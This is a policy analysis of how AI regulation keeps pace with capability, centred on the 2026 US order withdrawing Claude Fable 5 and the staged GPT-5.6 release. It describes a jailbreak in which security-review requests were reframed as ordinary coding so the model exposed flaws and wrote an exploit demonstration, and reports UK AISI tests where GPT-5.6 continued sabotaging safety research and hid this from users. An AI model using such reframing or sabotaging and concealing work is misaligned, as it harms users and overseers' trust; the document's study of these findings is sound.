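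These figures are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase over GPT-5 could have been anywhere from twofold to nearly thirtyfold. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

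A 500-fold longer horizon also does not mean 500 times the ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

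Fast growth in capability does not by itself make a rule obsolete. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring means the same thing whether a model can work alone for two minutes or two days. To show that a rule lags, one has to show that the change in capability kept it from serving its purpose.

### Which rules age fastest

Rules that name a technical quantity are the most likely to become outdated. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a similar one at 10<sup>26</sup>. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that both thresholds rest on the assumption that larger training runs are the main source of better models. Developers have since found that a model can also improve by using more computation on each answer. The *International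 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same example of how the technology can change while policymakers are still working on rules. A model just under the threshold that reasons for an hour might be more dangerous than one just over it that answers immediately.

Lists of specific practices also become outdated, mainly because they leave out practices that emerge later. The Act's first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Legislators had to amend the Act to add it, and it began to apply only in December 2026.

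Broader wording is the usual remedy. Marchant's chapter recommended principles instead of detailed prescriptions, along with expiry dates and compulsory reviews. Fifteen years later, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) similarly recommended technology-neutral language, a body with authority to interpret it, and parts that are explicitly open to revision. The AI Act already has some of these features. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk by its own decision and must keep the criteria current.

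But broad duties last longer partly because they leave the hard questions to someone else. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks from cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That wording could apply to many generations of models, but it does not specify how many hours a safeguard should withstand a skilled attacker or how many harmless requests it may block. Caputo accepts that rules must be somewhat specific to mean anything.

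In Europe, technical standards are meant to supply that detail, and a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption. The Act's flexible wording therefore moved much of the lag from the statute to the standards.

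### Late action and missing criteria

A government can be slow to act or slow to decide what would justify acting. The June 2026 directive came three days after Fable 5's launch, which is strong evidence that governments can keep up with a release schedule. But officials acted without an agreed standard for how serious a weakness had to be to justify intervention.

Missing criteria can also delay action, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. According to the preamble of the 2026 amendment (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun, and delayed those duties by 16 months.

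The Commission had wanted to start the countdown to compliance only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they will have to comply without the standards if those are delayed again.

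If criteria are settled, a developer should be able to work out before launch whether officials will let its model stay on sale. Anthropic could not have done so in June, and developers cannot check their own models against the secret tests under Executive Order 14409. A company subject to China's numerical pass marks can run much of the assessment itself, though settled criteria can still measure the wrong risks.

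Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff as its new powers took effect. With so few people, the Commission could take months to examine a model even if it had the authority and criteria to act.

### A simple model of time off the market

Suppose officials withdraw a model because of a flaw and will not allow it back until testers have checked a repair. If each step has to wait for the one before, then:

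time off the market = fix time + verification time + decision time

A fix can't reach users while the model is unavailable, so fix time here ends when the changed safeguard is ready for testing.

The table's baseline is a hypothetical 18-day outage in which the fix takes 3 days, verification takes 5 and the official decision takes 10. The total matches the length of the order against Fable 5, but the division into steps is invented. Each of the other rows shows the effect of changing one thing.

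| Hypothetical case | Fix | Verification | Decision | Days off the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| The developer works twice as fast | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 16.5 |
| Testers work twice as fast | 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Officials decide twice as fast | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Officials do their work while testers do theirs | 3 | 5 | 10, at the same time | 13 |

Even an instant fix would leave the model unavailable for 15 days. Cutting its fix time from months to days would therefore give a developer most of the benefit of faster fixes, and the remaining wait would depend mainly on testers and officials.

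The formula assumes that the first repair works. If testers reject each attempt with probability *p*, the developer needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, and the expected time becomes:

(fix time + verification time) / (1 − *p*) + decision time

If a 3-day fix fails half the time, the average outage rises from 18 days to 26. If the developer instead spends 5 days on each attempt and only one in five fails, the average falls to 22.5 days. The slower fix gets the model back sooner on average because fewer attempts are rejected, and each rejection requires another round of testing.

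AI may also shorten some of these steps more than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid gains on work that a computer can check automatically and weaker performance on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Retraining a classifier on labelled examples is fairly easy to check, while deciding whether a test would reveal the next jailbreak is closer to designing an evaluation. If this pattern holds for safeguards, fix time should fall faster than verification time, and testing will take up a growing share of each delay.

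### If every safeguard change needed approval

In a second hypothetical, a model stays on sale while its developer makes changes to it. The developer again takes 3 days to prepare each change and 5 to have it verified, and always finishes one change before starting the next, so it could make 45 changes in a year. If officials must also approve every change, and approval takes 30 days, each change takes 38 days and the developer can make only 9 in a year.

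That drop occurs only if the developer sits idle while it waits. If it can prepare the next change while officials review the last one, it can still deploy 41 changes in the first year. But each known flaw stays unfixed for 38 days instead of 8. Each new change also builds on others that officials have not approved yet, so one refusal could force the developer to redo several. The length of time users are exposed to each flaw is therefore a better measure of the harm such a rule does than the number of changes per year.

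The developer could also bundle several repairs into one application. This saves paperwork but makes it harder for testers to tell which repair caused a new problem.

Since people cannot foresee every harm, Collingridge wanted them to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. Safeguards on a hosted model are unusually corrigible because the developer can change them for every user at once. A rule requiring a 30-day approval for every change would remove much of that advantage and would itself make control "costly and slow". The argument is weaker where a single mistake could be catastrophic, since a quick correction afterwards would not undo the harm.

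A regulator could let developers tighten a safeguard immediately and report the change afterwards, and require approval only for loosening one. Developers could then respond quickly to a new jailbreak, though they might block too much and be slow to reverse it. Medical device regulators face a similar choice over which software updates need new approval.

### What a delay could do to safety work

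Another reply to the pacing argument is that waiting gives people time to gather evidence. In the 1970s, scientists paused some of the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the episode as a possible success but notes that so little was known that the researchers may simply have been lucky.

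The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, doubted that the action against Fable 5 would help. He expected other leading models to be a few months behind at most, and open-source ones less than a year. He thought the delay could be useful only if people used it to work out a collective response. His point about rivals applies mainly to whether a capability spreads. A developer can still use the delay to improve its own model's safeguards.

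A developer earns nothing from a model that is off the market, so its managers can more easily justify moving engineers to safeguards. But if those engineers had been working on another safety problem, the company may only have exchanged one risk for another. Anthropic expanded its cybersecurity safeguards team before Fable 5's launch, which shows that a developer may move staff without an outage.

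A deadline can focus a developer's effort if the developer knows what it must deliver and when. Under an order with no end date and no published criteria, it knows neither. Deadlines can also fail, as when the European standards bodies missed two.

Delay also gives outside testers more time. This helps when testers attack the model and the developer fixes the flaws they find, as in the repeated rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6. A model awaiting official approval gets no such benefit unless someone is still attacking it.

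The main technical drawback of a full withdrawal is the loss of live traffic. Real users reveal which harmless requests a classifier blocks by mistake, and real attackers try things that testers have not thought of. Anthropic runs new classifiers silently on live requests, which it cannot do for a model with no users. The developer can use old conversations or traffic to a weaker model instead, but people may ask a stronger model for different things. A staged release avoids part of this loss, although a small group of trusted partners will not behave much like the public.

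The people who understand the safeguards best have to spend time writing applications and answering questions to get approval, and some of that work may do little for safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts documents and review processes that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. But writing down the case for a change can reveal that the case is weak.

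The least visible harm of intervention may be that people find and report fewer flaws. If reporting a flaw can take a product off the market, a developer has a reason not to search thoroughly, and an outside researcher with friends at the company may not disclose a discovery. A duty to report could counter this, but only for flaws that someone has found and written down.

These effects leave different evidence.

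| Possible effect of a delay | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| More staff work on safeguards | Transfers begin after the order, and developers with similar flaws but no order make fewer |
| A deadline speeds the work | Comparable fixes finish sooner when a release date depends on them |
| Testers' feedback improves the fix | Testers find flaws during the delay that the developer had missed, and the developer repairs them before release |
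| Missing live data weakens the fix | Safeguards built during a withdrawal miss more attacks or block more harmless requests than those built with live traffic |
| Approval costs slow improvement | Known flaws stay open longer after an approval rule begins |
| People report fewer flaws | Reports fall after a withdrawal, while independent testers keep finding as many flaws as before |

The comparison groups matter because a serious jailbreak can cause a rush of safety work. Anthropic would have had reason to retrain its classifier in June even without the letter from Commerce. To credit the order with that work, a researcher would need to examine a similar flaw at a company that faced no order, or internal records of what managers had planned before the order arrived.

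The balance probably also changes with the length of the delay. If testers find most of the serious flaws in the first week, a second week will find fewer, while the developer keeps losing revenue and going without data from live use. UK AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 quickly, which favours a short period of intense testing over a long wait, although it expected that more remained.

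## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a released frontier model off the market for the first time. The dates are mostly clear, but the motives are harder to establish because most people who described the talks did so anonymously.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | |
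| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards | |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models | |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive | 0 |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | 0 |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department | 3 |
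| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations have Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 19 |

### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Fable 5, only to a limited group because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. By early June, about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 was the first version released to the public.

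Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told the government about the planned date several times and heard no objection. Another person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

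Officials had warned Anthropic that they would treat this release as the first test of the new executive order, according to sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). But the review process under that order did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no formal procedure to follow.

Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, called officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. A White House official told *Wired* that Amazon regularly tests the models it hosts. If the Politico source is right, the discovery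 resulted partly from government oversight.

Accounts of the next day also differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline but no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Both of these last two accounts may be partly right, since Anthropic did not withdraw the model within 90 minutes but could hardly have started a repair before it knew what the flaw was.

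President Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a separate licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

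The order formally allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5. When Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If the report is accurate, the nationality rule was a way to get the model withdrawn for everyone.

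Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that developers' automated jobs had stopped partway and that companies were rushing to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The administration refused Britain's request for an exemption. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people who might have worked on a fix were cut off.

### What the Amazon researchers found

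The researchers tested Fable 5 on programs with publicly known flaws and on others in which they had planted flaws. It refused to do a security review, but when they presented the work as ordinary programming, it helped and in doing so revealed where the flaws were. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this description to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

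Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

The tests support a narrower conclusion, that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere on these programs. A harder program might have revealed a difference between the models. thezvi, who thought the government's case was baseless, proposed checking this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found a flaw that weaker models missed. Some testers would attack the code using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others would use the weaker models. Anthropic's account of the case includes no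 such comparison.

Fox Business gave the most alarming description of the flaw, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Moussouris's account does not support this. She told the Washington Examiner that the research was narrow and had uncovered no new vulnerabilities in real programs. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but it is better evidence of what other models could do than of what Amazon found.

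After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers should block. Repairing simple or known flaws counts as benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk. Anthropic permits this in principle but blocks a large fraction of such requests as part of its safety margin. Finding flaws that no other widely available model can find counts as high-risk, and the classifiers should always block it. By these definitions, which officials did not have in June, most of what Amazon obtained was benign or low-risk, although Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit writing.

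### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it.

In the directive, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He offered no evidence for this and, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review noted, did not explain what intelligence work the models made possible. The remedy for that danger would be to control who receives the models.

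Sacks gave the jailbreak as the reason for the restriction. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the flaw. By his account, a better classifier should have been enough to get it lifted.

An administration official gave a third reason on the night of the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, the official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Fixing Fable 5 would not have met this condition.

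A fourth reason was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A source described this suspicion to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. According to thezvi, *The Verge* later attributed the story to confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

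Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When lawmakers asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the directive, so any new evaluation must have been very quick. If Kessler meant the testing before launch, officials already had those results when they let the launch proceed without objecting.

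The timing of the return does not show which reason mattered most. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, as one would expect from Sacks's account. But the 18 days also fit the unnamed official's expectation that the government would need "a few weeks" for its own systems.

### Two weeks of talks and a partial return

Anthropic's technical staff talked with officials almost every day after the order. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz.

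On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), roughly half the number that had used Mythos earlier in the month. Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, but neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz could establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy him.

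Withdrawing Mythos 5 over a jailbreak was odd, because Anthropic had deliberately given it fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and its vetted users already had access to much of what Fable 5's classifiers blocked. thezvi saw no reason to take it down, even if the threat from the jailbreak was real. Most of its 14 days offline were therefore probably spent vetting recipients and negotiating terms. The withdrawal makes more sense if the main worry was that foreign intelligence services would get the model, since a list of approved users does address that risk.

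Fable 5 took longer. Axios reported that by 27 June other agencies had decided it could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. Commerce had imposed the controls without a formal interagency review, which Kessler said it did not need. Removing them apparently required other agencies' approval, which would make such an order quicker to issue than to end.

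### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Fable 5 may still give some information, but the company says it would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders cannot check this against CAISI's own words because its public reports are reportedly on hold. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the government ordered it off the market. Those safeguards could still have had one serious gap, but the testers' view counts against any suggestion that Amazon had exposed a general weakness.

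No published account gives the time it took to train the classifier. The order lasted 18 days, which is an upper bound for training, testing and negotiation together, so training alone may have taken much less. If the agencies that had cleared Fable 5 by 27 June did so because of the new classifier, it was ready within 15 days, but it could equally have been ready in three. Work on the fix may have started slightly before the order, since it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, but the model had been public for only three days when the order was issued. The case therefore rules out a fix time of months for this one narrow flaw, but does not establish that the fix took only days.

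The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris wrote in June that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. Her first claim looks too strong, since Anthropic blocked the technique. The second held up better, because programmers who repair insecure code make requests very similar to the ones Amazon used.

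Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false positives, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining improved the classifier's detection of misuse and how much it simply widened the safety margin.

### Anthropic's commitments

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic in his letter of 30 June. The company would actively search for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with officials on procedures and standards for releasing both its existing models and later ones, and tell the government about malicious activity.

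Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement. When a new model advances capabilities that matter to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside them. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and give them the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. Anthropic promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

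Early access was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. That testing included Fable 5 and did not prevent the events of June. The promise to share new safeguards could affect future fixes more. Anthropic did not say whether it would wait for the government's results before deploying a new safeguard. Sharing it after deployment would add almost no delay, but waiting for the results would delay every fix by the length of the government's testing.

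Anthropic set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock and opened a programme for researchers to submit them. It also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The published accounts mention no penalty for breaking these commitments, but Commerce could issue another directive. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The company also had commercial reasons to settle. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the sale.

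### The argument over the directive

On 12 June Anthropic objected that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for recalling a model "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The technical premise is sound, because every safeguard now in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5.

But officials described a narrower standard. One told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A rule limited to the most capable models, and to developers who would not act on a known bypass, would not have applied to any rival product on sale in June. It would cover more models as other companies caught up, and Anthropic's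 objection would then apply unless officials also specified how serious a bypass had to be.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted that power to be based in statute and used through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts, and said the June order did not meet these standards.

The case for caution starts with Anthropic's own judgement that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of foreseeable national security risk that would prompt intervention with any other technology. On 12 June, officials could not know how broadly the technique would work. Users would have lost a few days of work if the model had been paused for a weekend, but without a pause, attackers could have done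 lasting damage if the technique had turned out to work broadly. Even thezvi thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards.

That reasoning is a better argument for a short pause than for an 18-day outage. Officials learned more about the flaw with each day of testing and meetings, so uncertainty became a weaker reason to keep the model offline.

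Outside critics focused on the process. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by publishing what threat it saw, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same problem.

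The motives for the order were open to speculation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its terms for military use. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, told followers he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Kahn reports that an unnamed source suggested Anthropic had hurt itself by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". The reviewer's politics would have mattered much less if there had been a published test for when a jailbreak justifies a recall.

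Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could make AI companies less open with the government, Nolan reports. Anthropic's new reporting programme suggests the opposite for now, but it does not show what another developer's partner would do after finding a similar flaw, knowing that telling the government might get the product withdrawn.

### What the order caused

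The order caused the withdrawal. Anthropic had kept Fable 5 online when officials asked it to take the model down, but it cut off access within five hours of receiving the order. No other event that evening explains the change.

The order probably caused the new classifier too. On 12 June Anthropic described the disclosed jailbreaks as benign or minor and stood by its existing defences. It therefore had little reason to move engineers onto the problem and block more of its customers' ordinary work. Without the order, Amazon might still have pressed for a repair, as an investor and supplier, and Anthropic might have fixed the flaw in a later update, but Anthropic had announced no plan to do so before the order.

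It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. On the published evidence, the classifier stopped people from getting help that weaker models already gave, and programmers were worse off for it. The closer testing and faster reporting of jailbreaks could be more valuable. But by the end of June, Anthropic had been discussing the government's approach to frontier models with officials for about ten weeks, so some of those commitments might have come without an order. Any benefit must also be weighed against the two weeks in which defenders had no access to Mythos 5, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that harmed them.

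One case also cannot show how other developers would respond. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, already had a dispute with the Pentagon, and had just doubled the staff working on these safeguards. A smaller company might have taken longer to train a classifier. The government might also have phoned a company with better political connections instead of issuing a directive.

If Anthropic or CAISI published the date on which testers received the new classifier, it would show how much of the 18-day outage was spent on the repair itself and how much on testing and official decisions.

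## Other American releases delayed by government or by the developer

The order against Fable 5 was the most forceful of several delays to American models in 2026. In spring, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to widen access to an earlier model, and in June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Later in the year, both companies chose to delay work themselves. These cases are relevant to whether safeguards improve more when officials seek a delay or when the developer chooses one.

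### The objection to a wider Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. The company then planned to add another 70. Around the start of May the White House said it opposed the plan, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

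The concern about computing power was unrelated to safeguards, so Anthropic could have addressed it by finding more servers but not by training a better classifier. The government also had its own interest in keeping capacity free. The White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt new Anthropic models even though the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

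National security is a more natural reason to limit a release, since a spy or criminal might get access through any added organisation. But Axios also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's abilities. If so, keeping Mythos from 70 more defenders would have done little to limit access to those abilities.

By early June about 200 firms had access, well above the 120 organisations that would have had it under the disputed plan. Officials may have dropped their objection, or Anthropic may have gone ahead without their agreement. The 70 organisations probably waited a few weeks, and neither of the government's reasons for objecting required Anthropic to change a safeguard in the meantime.

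### The request to limit GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. By the next day, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch.

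Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had objected to the expansion of Mythos Preview, but that model was already in limited use. Accounts differ slightly on who chose the first users. Axios' source called them "government-approved partners", whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

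The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. That cannot be the whole explanation if GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by May, because GPT-5.5 launched without such a request. Between the two launches, the president signed Executive Order 14409 and the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. The change in policy may therefore have mattered as much as the change in capability, although officials may also have rated GPT-5.5 lower than Axios did.

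The preview began on 26 June, and general release came 13 days later, on 9 July. Altman had told employees that he hoped to release the model more widely a "couple of weeks later", so the review took about as long as he expected. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

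The request may not account for all 13 days of OpenAI's delay. OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But it also gave its own reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. Some of the private testers who had received GPT-5.6 on 3 June were still attacking it in July.

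OpenAI's internal decisions also leave it unclear whether the company was ready for a full launch in June. In the preview system card, OpenAI said it had judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". It did not say they were sufficient for general availability until the final card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company's safety group might have approved a full launch in June if managers had asked, or it might have wanted more testing first. GPT-5.6 is therefore a probable but not clear-cut case of government control over timing.

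### Two system cards, 13 days apart

The two cards allow a partial check on what changed during the preview.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability |
| Blocking of hacking requests | Not among the headline points | Sol blocks about ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than previous models |
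| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | More than 700,000 GPU hours | More than 700,000 GPU hours |
| Sol's safe responses to the most severe biology prompts | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Harmless biology prompts that Sol did not needlessly refuse | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research | Not included | Included |

The tenfold figure is the strongest hint of a change. OpenAI introduced the figure by saying that it was taking "a more conservative approach" while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt. But the comparison is with previous models, not with the version that partners used in June, so the figure might have been just as true on the first day of the preview.

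Blocking more activity does not necessarily mean detecting misuse better, since OpenAI may only have lowered the threshold for blocking. OpenAI acknowledged that the measures could hinder harmless users, and it let people retry a prompt on a less capable model. One purpose of the preview was to find and reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release, but at launch OpenAI was still promising to reduce them.

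The identical biology scores suggest that OpenAI did not retrain the models' biology refusals between the two cards, though it may have reprinted the June results. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* reported just before the launch that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models' parameters, weights or architecture, and that the company had not answered Nextgov's questions. An answer would not have covered all of OpenAI's safeguards, because several of them operate outside the model.

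OpenAI repaired safeguards before the general release, since it worked to fix each universal jailbreak that UK AISI found. But outside testing had begun more than three weeks before the preview. Without a date for each repair, nobody outside the company can tell which ones it made in the extra 13 days and which it would have made anyway.

The final card contains more evidence about the model's behaviour. UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an AI research agent, would deliberately do safety research badly. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage when the model started a task from the beginning. When testers put the model into a task where sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage privately but did not tell the user. The institute advised caution about the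 low rates, partly because the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

Publishing these results informs the public about the model but does not strengthen its safeguards. A developer can also publish such tests without delaying a release. On 3 August, almost four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added to the same card an account of GPT-Red, an AI system it trains to find new attacks.

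### Government testing of later models

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all reached users later in 2026. Their developers had agreed to let the government test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024, and Google agreed in May 2026, along with Microsoft and xAI. The companies agreed to provide versions with few or no safeguards, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Testers can then measure what a model could do for an attacker who had defeated every protection.

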